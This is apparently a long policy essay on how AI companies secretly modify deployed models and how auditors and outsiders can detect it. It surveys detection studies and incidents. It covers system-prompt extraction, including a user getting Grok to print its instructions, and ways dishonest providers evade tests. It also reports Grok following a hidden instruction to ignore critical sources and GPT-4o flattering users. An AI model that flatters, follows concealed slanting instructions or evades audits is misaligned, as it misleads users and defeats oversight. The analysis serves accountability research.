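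Readers therefore got METR's conclusion and a fairly candid account of what was missing, but they could not check the reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

A committee of the British House of Commons tried to get the unredacted report. On 27 November, its chair asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides who sees the evidence. A legal duty to share it in confidence with regulators and auditors could remove that choice while still keeping the evidence from competitors.

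### Independence, staff and leaks

Some evaluators are wary of asking the public to trust their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues from her experience at METR that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a bad one, and companies can choose "overly-friendly evaluators." She adds that competing developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult.

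Her argument concerns open scientific questions, such as whether people might lose control of AI. It applies less to whether a prompt matches its fingerprint, since any competent auditor would get the same result, but it applies fully to whether a company had a good enough reason to weaken an answer. An authority could publish its reasoning on such questions even if it withheld the trigger.

METR has published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence that access didn't make it timid. It also doesn't depend on fees, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs companies to give it access, and a company that felt badly treated could choose another auditor next time. An authority could remove that pressure by assigning auditors itself. Auditors would also have to become more suspicious of developers. After a 2025 review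 of an Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

How many staff the authority needs depends on whom it inspects. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks. Inspecting five large developers twice a year at that scale would take about 280 person-weeks, or the work of roughly six people. An authority could afford that, although it would have to compete with AI companies for qualified people. It could not inspect thousands of shops and banks this way. For them, a short filing, a log and occasional spot checks would be more realistic.

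An auditor who knows the triggers of every company's safeguards would also be an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Auditors can reduce the risk by reading the files on the company's premises and taking away only the fingerprints. But they would still remember what they had read, and some may later work for a competitor.

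### When the government wants the modification

Telling regulators in confidence works badly if the government is behind the modification. A government that had pressed a company to make its model present government policies favourably would have no reason to object to seeing the steering vector in a confidential filing. The filings could also show officials which controls already exist and how precisely a company can target them.

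Carmakers' filings carry less of this risk, because a government has little to gain from cars that secretly pollute more. For political subjects, the authority would need to be independent of ministers, and auditors from outside the government should see the same files. The public notice matters most here, because if companies had to announce every class of modification that affects political answers, with no exception for official requests, a company that secretly made such a change for a minister would be breaking the law. A public log of fingerprints would also let journalists see that something changed a week before an election, but not what.

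### What users would still not know

This arrangement helps the shopper less than it helps the auditor. She may learn that the shop's assistant promotes partner brands, but not that it promoted Alder in the answer she is reading. The most effective notice in the persuasion experiments showed people the chatbot's instructions, but the shop's instructions would be in a confidential filing that the shopper would never see.

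Confidential review suits a safeguard against weapons research better than it suits paid promotion. Users have little claim to know what triggers the safeguard, whereas a shop can label a promotion in one line. An auditor can stop the shop from lying about Birch, but can't consent to a sales pitch on the shopper's behalf. An engineer who got weaker answers because of a faulty classifier also wouldn't be told when an auditor found the fault, unless the authority could order the company to contact the people affected, as regulators can order a carmaker to recall its cars.

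## What outsiders can detect without being told

The shopper, a journalist, a rival shop or a researcher could also try to find the Alder instruction. They would have only black-box access, meaning they could send requests and read the answers. If that were enough to expose hidden modifications, companies would expect to get caught, and a disclosure duty would be less necessary and easier to enforce.

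Since 2024, researchers have made black-box tests much cheaper and more sensitive. The tests work well for changes that affect every answer but poorly for changes that a company applies to only a few requests.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model draws its words at random, so it can answer the same question differently without having been modified. A tester therefore has to collect many answers from two sources and estimate whether both sets come from the same probability distribution.

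In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed an early version of this test for commercial services. They had a model continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text about ten times each, and did the same with a reference copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. If continuations from the same source resemble each other more than continuations from different sources do, the two sources probably differ.

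The researchers tried the test on models with watermarked output and on quantised models, whose owners store the weights less precisely to save money. In a typical case, it detected the alteration 77.4% of the time. Fine-tuning a model only on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia text, and the test detected the difference more than half the time. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

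The method needs a trustworthy reference for comparison. Anyone can run an unaltered copy of Llama, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Claude. A tester would have to use older answers from the same service, which could reveal a later change but not a restriction present from the first day, as Fable 5's was.

A dishonest provider can also evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a quantised copy answered only a fifth of the requests, Gao's test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style could not tell quantised models from the originals, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. A provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is didn't help much, because the answers gave at most its family and developer,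 and a system prompt could often make it give a false answer.

### Tests that need only one word

Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its leading candidates for the next token. These reveal much more than the returned token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the letter "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log probabilities in two batches of ten answers. This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

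Parameter-efficient fine-tuning was much harder to detect than full fine-tuning. In one small model, a single step of low-rank adaptation, a parameter-efficient method, changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of full fine-tuning.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method also needs providers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, did so. Anthropic's did not as of March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

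*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's text output. Testers look for prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. With the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same token every time, but on a tied prompt it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

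Each check takes 15 requests, three for each of five prompts. The initial search for tied prompts takes more, though on most services it took fewer than 1,500 requests to find one. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One of these matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters.

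A test this sensitive also detects harmless changes, such as new server software. The researchers think companies should disclose those too, since they can make experiments impossible to repeat. But a positive result doesn't show whether the company has slanted the model or replaced some hardware.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tell models apart by asking them to pick a letter, number or colour at random, since each model picks some answers more often than others. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, reliably distinguished 16 models from one another. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, but the test also needs 5,000 earlier answers from a trusted source for comparison. Hidden instructions can also trigger an alarm in this test.

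The researchers also kept the model the same and changed only its instructions and settings. A system prompt that asked for lowercase answers made one DeepSeek model fail at least 99% of its audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier and passed at least 69% of its audits after minor changes. The audits never detected some larger changes. Neither a pass nor a failure therefore settles whether there is a hidden prompt. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers, also warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, because a test covers only the questions the tester asked.

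### Why answers can't show which layer changed

Sending more requests would not solve this problem, because Camargo proves that a company can produce practically any pattern of answers just by adjusting token scores.

Let P(w) be the probability that the unmodified model gives to each possible next token w, and let Q(w) be the probability the company would like it to have. The only condition is that Q must lie within the model's support, meaning that it gives no probability to a token that P makes impossible. The proof takes four steps:

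1. Without any adjustment, P(w) = e^z(w) / Z, where z(w) is the token's score and Z is the total of e^z(w) over all tokens.
2. The company adds ln(Q(w) / P(w)) to each score.
3. The numerator for each token becomes e^z(w) × Q(w) / P(w), which equals Z × Q(w).
4. The probabilities in Q add up to 1, so the new total is still Z. Dividing by it gives exactly Q(w).

Another company could train a model that gives the probabilities Q without any adjustment. Users would see each token equally often from either system. An answer is a series of tokens drawn this way, so they would also see each whole text equally often.

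In the kettle example, Alder has a score of −1 and Birch a score of 0, which gives them probabilities of 26.9% and 73.1%. If the shop wants 80% and 20%, it adds ln(0.8 / 0.269) = 1.09 to Alder's score and ln(0.2 / 0.731) = −1.30 to Birch's. The scores are now 0.09 and −1.30, and Alder's probability is e^0.09 / (e^0.09 + e^−1.30), or 80%. A fine-tuned model with scores of 1.39 and 0 would also recommend Alder 80% of the time. A tester who saw Alder in 80 of 100 answers couldn't tell whether the shop had adjusted the scores or fine-tuned the model.

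The tester could still detect that Alder's share had risen from 27% if she had an earlier set of answers, but the result limits her ability to attribute the rise to a particular cause.

The proof shows only that score adjustments can imitate any other layer, not that a system prompt or steering vector can. Camargo extends the point to those layers informally, arguing that their effects overlap. An exact imitation would also require a new adjustment for every token in every context, and a real company would probably use something simpler. If the shop added 1.5 to Alder's score everywhere, the odds of Alder against any other token would rise by a factor of about 4.5 in every sentence. An instruction to praise Alder would raise them more in some sentences than in others. A tester with log probabilities and a reference copy could check which pattern appears, which would make one explanation more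 likely but wouldn't prove it.

A law could require the company to explain a shift in a model's answers that outsiders have detected. The tester would then need to show only that the answers had changed, and the company would have to identify the layer responsible.

### When a change affects few requests

If a restriction affects 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic expected of Fable 5's original one, the chance that *n* random requests all miss it is 0.9997ⁿ. For a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

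n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000

A test of 250 requests would have about a 7% chance of including an affected one, and a 15-request check would have less than half a percent. These figures are too high for the tests above, because the 0.03% applies to real customer requests, and a request to pick a colour has practically no chance of triggering a safeguard against AI research.

Outsiders can also miss much more common faults. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks (Chauvin et al., 2026).

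One weakened answer also proves little, because it looks like an ordinary poor one. Anthropic published no such figures, but suppose the model answers badly 10% of the time normally and 40% of the time when the company weakens it. In 10,000 random requests, about 1,000 answers would be bad for ordinary reasons. The restriction would affect about three of the 10,000 requests, and perhaps one of those three would get a bad answer. The overall rate would rise from 10% to 10.009%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 170 million answers from the restricted model and as many from an unrestricted one.

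Targeted probes make the restriction much easier to detect. If the tester asks only about systems for training language models, and half of those requests trigger the restriction, five requests give a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. The rate of bad answers rises to 25%, and about 100 answers from each model are enough to detect the difference.

In June 2026, however, a tester would have known where to look only because Anthropic had described the restriction in the system card. She would also have had no unrestricted Fable 5 for comparison. She could have checked whether Fable 5 outperformed the older Opus 4.8 on most programming tasks but not on the restricted kind. Such a gap would have been suspicious, though a new model can also be weak at something by accident.

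The shop's preference for Alder would be easier to find. Suppose the developer's plain model recommends Alder 27% of the time and the shop's assistant recommends it 62% of the time. With about 28 answers from each, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Camargo suggests asking for each comparison both ways ("compare Alder with Birch" and "compare Birch with Alder") so that the order of the names doesn't affect the result.

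A tester who doesn't know the product could search for it, but testing 1,000 products at the usual significance level would produce about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these but require about 85 answers from each side for every product, or 170,000 in all. At the prices in Miao and colleagues' study, where the answers were also very short, this would cost between about $2 and $33. A consumer group could afford that, but the shop's chat window might not allow so many questions.

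A tester's search fails if the company applies the modification only to certain people and the tester isn't one of them. The people affected would have to compare the answers they get with those other people get, and they would first need a reason to do so.

### Filters and fallback

An output filter that blocks a whole answer is easy to notice. A tester can sometimes also tell whether a filter checks the user's request or the model's answer. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes two black-box tests, one for each case. Both start from a list of known filters, so they may miss one that a company built privately.

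A filter that deletes a sentence praising Birch is harder to detect. It doesn't affect the model's first token, so one-token tests would miss it. The tester would have to collect full answers about Birch and similar brands, and check whether some kinds of praise appeared for the other brands but never for Birch.

Fallback is easier to detect because the second model tends to give different answers. In simulations based on real answers, Miao and colleagues needed 25 requests to identify a complete substitute from a list of candidates with 98% accuracy. They could also estimate what share of requests the substitute answered. With 500 answers to each of their five questions, their typical error was under two percentage points.

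This would be a good way to check a company that admits to using a weaker model when its servers are busy, but it would not work for a fallback like Fable 5's, which depends on the subject. The method relies on every request having the same chance of reaching the substitute, and a classifier for biology would send none of the questions about colours and letters to the older model. A tester would have to ask about biology and then recognise Opus 4.8 from its answers, though Anthropic's notices make that unnecessary.

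### Recovering hidden prompts

A system prompt is easier to expose than the other layers because it is text the model can repeat. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had a software agent try to recover hidden prompts from 41 commercial models, with 20 attempts for each, and counted all 41 as successes. When they tested defences on four leading models, telling the model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6%, and warning it about known extraction techniques reduced it by 18.4%.

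The perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers didn't have the real prompts of most of these models and counted an attempt as successful when repeated tries produced similar text. A model can be consistently wrong, and 26.8% of the models misidentified their own developer. The agent also reached the models through an API, where the customer normally writes the system prompt, so some of the recovered text may describe behaviour learned in training rather than an actual system prompt.

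In one case, the researchers could check the result. They recovered the instructions for a component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and compared them with a copy that others had extracted from the software. The wording differed, but the two versions scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that existing techniques for recovering system prompts do worse as prompts become longer and more structured, and when the product shows only part of the model's output.

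The shopper could probably extract the shop's one-line instruction fairly easily, but only if she suspected it was there. If the software added the line only to questions about kettles, a general request for the system prompt would not reveal it. The shop could also say that its assistant had made the text up, and she could not prove otherwise.

### What a model's reasoning gives away

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can expose a hidden instruction even when nobody asks about it. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave eight such models a hidden directive and told them never to mention their instructions. The directives came in 100 pairs, each with a harmless one, such as using only metric units, and a harmful one, such as promoting a fictional investment product.

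Five of the eight models mentioned their instructions more often in their reasoning when the directive was harmful. The difference was largest in Qwen3-14B, at 13.9 percentage points. Of the other three models, two mentioned their instructions almost every time and one hardly ever did.

Another AI model then read the reasoning and tried to work out the directive. Even when the reasoning didn't mention any instructions, the model named the specific target of a harmful directive 82% of the time. On the same set of tasks, it succeeded 80.6% of the time from the reasoning and 58.2% from the final answer alone. Outsiders often have only the answer, because many products hide the reasoning or show a processed version of it.

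The harmful directives were also fairly blatant. When the researchers separated harm from conflict with the model's assigned role, the conflict explained most of the exposure. A financial expert has to argue against his expertise to push a fake investment, but recommending Alder fits a shop assistant's job, so the reasoning may reveal very little. For harmless directives, the AI reader did no better than chance on four of the eight models.

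### Asking a model whether someone is steering it

Fable 5's users probably could not have relied on the model itself to notice a steering vector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several Claude models could do this. He told each model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added a vector for a concept such as dust or poetry, and asked whether it detected anything. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without a vector.

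A user would do much worse. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the vector.

Later researchers disagree about what the positive reports mean. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they pushed models towards a concept through the prompt instead of their activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, despite instructions to distinguish the two. The models may therefore detect that something is odd without detecting steering specifically. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a simpler problem in a small Llama model, where steering made "yes" a more likely answer to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had checked for this effect in Opus 4.1 and did not find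 it.

Even a model that detects the steering may not be able to identify its effect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two large open models with 821 concepts and concluded that the models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying which one. An engineer would learn from such a detection that something was wrong, but not that the company had weakened his answer.

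Models could get better at detecting and reporting modifications to themselves. In the open models studied in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), suppressing the tendency to refuse raised detection by 53%, with few extra false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers trained models to detect steering. A developer could use such training to make its model more open about modifications, but could presumably also train it to stay silent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model with an artificially added pain state that changed its behaviour could learn to name that state without error. Without such training, its reports rarely exceeded those in the control trials.

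If an intervention is rare, a model's "yes" when asked whether it is being steered would be very weak evidence. Suppose 300 in a million requests are steered, and the model detects 20% of these but gives a false alarm in 1% of the rest, a rate compatible with Lindsey's finding of no false alarms in 100 trials. The model would then give about 60 correct "yes" answers and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred would be right. Users can't measure the false-alarm rate themselves, because only the company can switch the steering off.

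### How the layers compare

The studies tested some layers more thoroughly than others. None of the detection experiments by Gao, Cai, Chauvin, Miao and their colleagues included steering vectors, so the figure for steering comes from the hypothetical examples above. A steering vector applied to every request would probably change most answers enough for the general tests to detect it.

| Layer | Trace it leaves | Test that can find it | Requests needed | What defeats the inference |
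|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text the model can repeat; different answers | Prompt recovery, or a comparison with reference answers | About 20 attempts to recover it; 250 to compare answers | Invented or incomplete text; instructions added only for certain subjects |
| Activation steering | No text; different answers on the chosen subject | A comparison on that subject; the model's own reports are unreliable | Roughly 30 to 100 answers from each source if the tester knows the subject | An unknown subject; no unsteered model for comparison |
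| Output filter | Blocked answers or missing statements | Tests for known filters; matched questions about similar subjects | A few for an obvious block; many full answers for silent deletions | Privately built filters; fluent rewriting |
| Fallback | Another model's habits | Repeated multiple-choice questions | 250, plus 5,000 for the reference | Switching by subject; a similar model used for few requests; recognised test questions |
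| Full fine-tune | Small shifts in almost every answer | Log probabilities or tied prompts | 15 to 20 per check, after an initial set-up | No answers from before the change; server updates that look the same |
| PEFT | Much smaller shifts, and only while the added weights are active | The same tests, with less success | More than for a full fine-tune; about 10,000 random requests to reach it once if it affects 0.03% | Loading the added weights only for chosen requests or users |

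## Whether companies disclose changes without being forced to

Outsiders can easily miss a hidden change, so users depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Changes to popular AI products caused at least eight public controversies between February 2024 and April 2026, and the Fable 5 dispute followed in June. In most of these cases, users complained first and the company explained itself within days. Some of the changes were deliberate, but others were mistakes that no rule could have made the company disclose in advance.

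### Gemini's image requests

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini assistant the ability to generate images of people. It soon produced the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Burtell and Mahmood cite, and it refused some harmless requests. Morris (2024) reported on 22 February, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, that Google had paused the feature about three weeks after launch.

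The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. He wrote that Google had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become far more cautious than intended.

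Raghavan didn't say which layer Google had changed, but it was probably the user's prompt. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI began adding words such as "Black" or "female" to requests for its DALL-E 2 image generator in July 2022 without showing users, and Gemini seemed to do something similar. Some users reportedly exposed Gemini's additions by asking for a person "with a sign that says" and leaving the sentence unfinished, so the added words appeared on the sign. Google's apology was quick and fairly frank, but a reader who saw only the word "tuned" might well have thought that Google had retrained the model.

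### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Soon after xAI, which Elon Musk runs, released Grok 3 in February 2025, someone on the social network X asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print all the instructions it was following. eWeek reports that the list included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and said xAI removed it once users pointed it out. The company said it left Grok's prompts open for users to inspect. But The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompt also included an instruction not to display the prompt. Babuschkin called this a precaution against its text slipping into answers by accident.

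On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. A *New York Times* reporter documented the behaviour the same day. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). X appears to have deleted many of the replies, which made it harder for outsiders to study what happened.

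xAI acknowledged that someone had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, but it did not name the person or publish the altered wording. Users had only Grok's own account of the instruction, which the model could have made up. The company promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and the publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The public would be able to "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok," it said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online.

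Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July to code outside the chatbot's main prompt had brought back a set of old instructions. They were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company removed instructions one at a time to find the harmful ones, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." It published the harmful instructions, with an apology, on the Friday night after the update.

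xAI's July statement was more informative than the one in May, since it included the wording of the instructions and explained how they had affected the answers. If the account is correct, the July incident was an ordinary software fault. The February and May incidents are harder to classify, because in each case someone at xAI deliberately wrote an instruction that the company said it had not approved. Outsiders can't check the company's claim. Both instructions suited Musk's public positions, but this doesn't show that he or anyone senior asked for them.

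### An update OpenAI thought too minor to announce

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one it had trained further. Users found the new version much more flattering. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

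OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin." He was much happier with the follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

In that longer account, OpenAI said it had made several changes to the training that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept flattery under control. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well and the company went ahead.

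OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update poorly. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not "proactively announce it," and its release notes had too little detail about what had changed. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI did not intend the flattery, but it chose not to announce the update. It had no apparent reason to conceal a personality change that it believed users would like. It misjudged how much the change would matter to them. Under a rule that let companies decide which updates were important enough to disclose, OpenAI probably still would not have disclosed this one.

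OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. It tests candidate models on small groups of users before launch, but doesn't say in its account whether those users know they are getting a different model.

### Requests sent to a different model

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some answers seemed to come from another model. On 27 September, a user traced the cause using technical data the service sent to the app. That investigation led to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which identifies a model called gpt-5-chat-safety that was answering some messages.

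Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said the system could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," deciding separately for each message. He added that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked."

OpenAI had said in a blog post on 2 September that it would route some conversations to another model, but it described this as a safeguard for people in "acute distress." That was a narrower purpose than the one Turley later confirmed. According to The Decoder, the user's tests found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered a switch. OpenAI didn't tell users when a switch happened unless they asked, and most people would have had no reason to ask.

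The objections resembled those made to Fable 5 nine months later. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater." In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another subscriber wrote that support staff had described the switching as a test. This user paid for access to GPT-4o but couldn't lock a conversation to it.

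OpenAI had a serious reason for the safeguard, since a vulnerable person may need a more careful answer, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't display the model's name beside the answer. The company's May promise covered updates to ChatGPT's models, and OpenAI could say that it doesn't apply to a router because a router changes only which model answers.

OpenAI later published more about the models themselves. On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and 24 days later it released test results in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI reported that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

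A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A subscriber who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it was suddenly slower and felt different. He turned on the tool's logs, which listed the older GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, and posted the evidence on a programmers' forum (*Ask HN*, 2026).

The switch to a different model was part of a safeguard against hacking. In its description of a programme for security researchers, OpenAI had warned that developers doing security work might be affected while it adjusted its classifiers, but the warning did not mention a different model. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes a plan to notify people when these checks had rerouted them and explain how to regain access by verifying their identity. Companies using the API were to get an error message in the same situation.

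The rerouting was a deliberate safeguard, but some of it reportedly came from a bug that flagged people who had done nothing suspicious. Without a notice, wrongly flagged subscribers could not easily know that they had anything to appeal. OpenAI had not tried very hard to hide the switch, since the logs contained the right model name, but it had left users to find it themselves.

### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

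From early March 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. They described different symptoms at different times. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it gives the dates and causes:

- On 4 March, it reduced the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long periods of thinking had made the tool appear frozen. Users said it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
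- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it after every later message. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and users ran through their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to shorten final answers. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

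Neither the model's weights nor the API had changed, so a researcher who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first either. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug from its engineers, who needed more than a week to find it.

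Goldman describes Anthropic as "quietly rolling out" changes to Claude Code. This is unfair in one respect, because the company had explained the reduced reasoning effort in a dialog box inside the tool. After the first complaints, it also added startup notices and a visible effort setting, but most users kept the new default. They still disliked the result after being told about the change, though anyone who understood the notice could raise the effort again.

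Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account and credited users' reports with helping it find the faults. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems." But Anthropic published its explanation 50 days after the first change. A dated public log of the intended changes on 26 March and 16 April would have given users and researchers somewhere to start looking, although no disclosure duty could have made Anthropic announce a bug it didn't know about.

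The company promised broader tests of prompt changes, gradual releases and more explanations of its product decisions. It also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it launched Fable 5 with a restriction designed to degrade the model's performance on some requests.

### Suspicions without confirmation

Companies leave some complaints about model behaviour unexplained. After the February 2025 incident, Grok named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation less readily than before. The Decoder's article on the May incident reports that tests in April found these softer answers, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected another method, such as adjusted token probabilities or a fine-tune. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

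That reply confirmed nothing. An ordinary model update or different search results could have produced the same answers, and Camargo's proof implies that no one could tell from the answers alone which layer was responsible.

Later in 2026, some OpenAI customers suspected that they were getting smaller models than they had chosen. One subscriber wrote in *Three possible bugs* that requests to a "Pro" model appeared to go to GPT-5.5 mini, but said the problem might be limited to that account. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, users discussed signs that Codex was mixing two models. One user reported that Codex gave June 2024 as its training cutoff, but it gave the same date with both models the user tested, so the date was poor evidence of a switch. A programming tool might also use a small model for minor background tasks, which would be a hidden modification only if it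 affected the answer in a way the customer had not agreed to.

These complaints may be mistaken, but they arise when people have learned that silent switching is possible and have no reliable way to rule it out. A notice naming the model would help honest companies as well as their customers.

### What companies publish voluntarily

Voluntary disclosure varies a lot between companies. In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* described xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies to have made their system prompts public. Anthropic's published prompts are for its Claude apps, but the instruction that caused trouble in April 2026 belonged to Claude Code, a separate product.

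OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a model spec. Burtell and Mahmood write that most companies publish no such document, and that even the published ones lack the detail needed to check a model against its developer's intentions. A spec can also accurately state what a developer wants without describing how the deployed model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company updated GPT-4o, but the approval process did not test for it, and for a few days users got a model that did not follow the spec.

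Changelogs are useful mainly when they are specific. OpenAI had release notes in April 2025, but it has acknowledged that they contained too little about GPT-4o's new behaviour. Anthropic's changelog for the Fable 5 system card covers edits to that document, but not every change to the model's classifiers or prompts.

Companies differ in how they disclose fallback to another model. Anthropic now shows a notice beside the answer in its own Fable apps, while under OpenAI's 2025 arrangement ChatGPT identified the model only when asked. A fallback notice doesn't reveal a steering vector or an altered prompt, because in those cases the model the user chose still answers.

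Outsiders have little evidence on whether published prompts match those in use. They can extract a prompt and compare it with the published text, but the model may misquote it. The July 2025 incident shows how a mismatch can occur without any intention to deceive. xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, then said that an update had unexpectedly loaded instructions the company had already retired. Someone who read only the current prompt would not have known that Grok was also following the old instructions. Even an exact copy of the prompt in use would not reveal fine-tunes, filters or changes to token scores.

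### Transparency scores

The broadest comparison of voluntary practice is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford University, which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December 2025, gives these results for some of the 13 companies:

| Company or group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |
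| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

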